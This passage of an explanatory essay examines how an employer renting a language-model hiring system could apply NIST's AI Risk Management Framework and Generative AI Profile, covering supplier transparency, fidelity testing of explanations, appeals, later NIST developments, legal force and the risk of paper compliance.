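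NIST's advice on trade secrets is harder to follow. It recommends policies on knowing what data a supplier trained its model on and what algorithms it uses to train and run it (Govern 6.1). It also recommends testing outside systems in ways that meet the need for transparency "without exposing proprietary algorithms" (Manage 3.1). An auditor working under a confidentiality agreement might be able to do both, but the Playbook doesn't explain how a small customer would persuade a model company to accept one. The Playbook also suggests that organisations document how they will ensure "a level of explainability or interpretability" when a third party created the AI, but the employer might have to write that it can't do so.

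The Playbook's most useful suggestion for such a customer, under Map 4.2, is to treat a supplier that prevents or hampers risk-mapping as a sign of increased risk. Under Manage 3.1, the Playbook also lists sparse documentation and inconsistent release schedules as possible warning signs. The employer can therefore use a supplier's refusal to share information as evidence. This works best when some suppliers are more open than others. If every closed-model company refuses to share its weights, the refusals don't help the employer choose between them. A company may also be protecting its weights from theft rather than hiding a fault.

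Measure 1.3 is easy to satisfy because it calls for internal experts who weren't front-line developers "and/or" independent assessors. Nobody at the employer developed the hiring system, so any of its own experts would qualify. The provision also doesn't specify how much access they should have. NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook, recommends checking that assessors have enough independence and resources, and looking for clusters of serious failures as well as measuring average performance.

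### Explaining a rented model

For Measure 2.9, NIST recommends models that people can understand directly, such as decision trees, "when possible or available". It also recommends post-hoc explanations. Because these may not accurately summarise a complex system, NIST advises organisations to test them for properties such as *fidelity*, which is how closely an explanation matches the model.

The employer could run a fidelity test. Suppose the product's output lists a missing licence as the reason for 200 rejections and says that each applicant would have advanced with one. The employer adds a licence to all 200 applications and runs them again. If 180 advance, the explanation correctly predicted the system's behaviour 90% of the time. If only 40 advance, the employer should stop giving applicants that explanation. Even if all 200 advanced, the test would show only that the explanation predicts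 verdicts, not that it is the internal reason for them.

NIST also recommends identifying inputs, such as ZIP codes, that could act as proxies for demographic group membership. The employer could test the effect of obvious potential proxies in resumes, such as graduation year, but a language model could combine several seemingly neutral details into a proxy that the employer did not think to test.

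The employer could avoid much of this work by choosing a simpler product, such as a disclosed formula with a few weighted factors. The formula would probably work less well on free-text resumes, and someone would still have to decide whether the factors were fair. Under Manage 2.1, NIST also recommends considering workable alternatives that don't use AI, which here would mean recruiters reading the applications.

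If the employer keeps the language model, Measure 1.1 calls for the employer to document any risks that it can't or won't measure. The employer could record that it doesn't know the model's internal reasons for rejections. This record would be useful if a senior manager read it before deciding whether the system was acceptable for hiring.

The rejected applicant might benefit more from Measure 3.3, which calls for ways to report problems and appeal. A recruiter can reconsider an application without knowing why the model rejected it, so an appeal could correct an unfair result without explaining it. However, it would help only applicants who suspected a mistake and complained.

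### The Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote the framework for all kinds of AI. In July 2024, it added the Generative AI Profile, a supplement for AI that produces text, images and other content. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify the risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them.

An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the 12 risks the profile covers. One is "value chain and component integration", roughly the risk of building on other companies' models, software and data.

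The profile groups its suggested actions under the framework's existing provisions. According to a list on myctrl.tools, the actions for Govern 6.1 include updating the checks an organisation makes before buying generative AI and keeping an inventory of all third parties with access to its content. The employer's inventory should therefore include the model company as well as the vendor, because applicants' resumes pass through both.

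The suggested actions under Govern 6.2 include documenting supply-chain risks to identify over-reliance on third parties. If the employer keeps a second vendor's product as a backup but both vendors rent the same model, a fault in that model could affect both products at once. The employer can't tell this from the vendors' names, so it would have to ask each vendor which model it uses.

### Changes since 2024

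NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026. The introduction to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains that the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These removals could affect the framework's provisions on workforce diversity, for example, but don't require changes to those on outside suppliers or explanations.

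In July 2026, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a new NIST service would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, which should make models less likely to score highly through memorisation.

In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extent to which AI improves people's ability to do something. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for its AI work, as on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated in September 2026. Better evaluations would help buyers compare models, but an uplift score wouldn't explain why a job application was rejected.

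It is also unclear who should do what when an outside model fails. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin about the resulting report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, an employer whose system starts rejecting qualified applicants after an update will probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

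### Does the framework have legal force?

NIST can't fine a company for ignoring the framework, but an AI law that Texas passed in 2025 gives the guidance some legal weight. Under that law, a company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company can qualify for this protection without being able to explain a model's decisions.

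Regulators may also use voluntary guidance to judge whether a company has been diligent. KPMG (2026) thinks they could use a related NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity in this way.

NIST does not examine ordinary employers, but some industries have regulators with their own rules on AI. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, has a framework for bank examiners that covers uses of AI such as credit decisions. It has sections on vendor risk, documentation and independent challenge, so a bank that rents a model should expect its examiners to ask about it.

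A contract can make the framework binding between two companies. A clause that only required the vendor to "follow the NIST framework" would add little, because users of the framework can choose which provisions to follow. The employer would do better to name the information it wants, such as the model details listed under Measure 2.9.

NIST asks for explanations more directly than the EU AI Act does. Measure 2.9 begins "The AI model is explained", whereas the Act requires a high-risk system's instructions to cover, "where applicable", the system's ability to help explain its outputs. But the Act gives some authorities powers to examine models and some people a right to an explanation. Under the NIST framework, the employer can only ask the vendor, the vendor can only ask the model company, and either supplier can refuse.

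### Flexibility and paperwork

The main argument for a voluntary framework is that it can suit very different organisations. A small employer could start with an inventory and a few tests, while a bank could adopt every provision. NIST can also adapt the guidance to new risks without waiting for a new law, and can recommend practices that would be unreasonable as legal requirements. For example, a law that required every company to explain its model fully might, if taken literally, ban large language models, because nobody can yet fully explain how they work.

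The framework can also be demanding for an organisation that follows it. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the advocacy group EPIC emphasises that NIST urges companies to take responsibility for the outside systems they integrate and to stop using AI tools that prove untrustworthy. An employer that followed this advice might well stop using a hiring product if the vendor refused to document it.

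Critics of voluntary frameworks worry that organisations will produce documents without reducing risks, and the NIST framework makes this fairly easy. Ten of the 13 provisions under Measure 2, which covers the evaluation of AI systems, call for documentation. The employer could write a policy on suppliers, list the hiring system, record the 94% and note that the vendor had declined to explain the model. It would then have a document for many of the provisions but know no more about why the system rejects people. The framework also sets no maximum acceptable risk, so the employer could decide that this was good enough.

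NIST recognises part of this problem. It says that using the framework alone won't give organisations the right incentives, and that effective risk management needs commitment from senior leaders. In 2023, it left future evaluations to determine how much the framework improves the trustworthiness of AI systems.

Paper compliance seems a bigger danger with rented models than with models built in-house. A developer that documents a fault can usually try to fix it, but the employer may have to either tolerate the fault or stop using the product. If the employer has already replaced most of its recruiters with the system, it will have a strong incentive to tolerate the fault.
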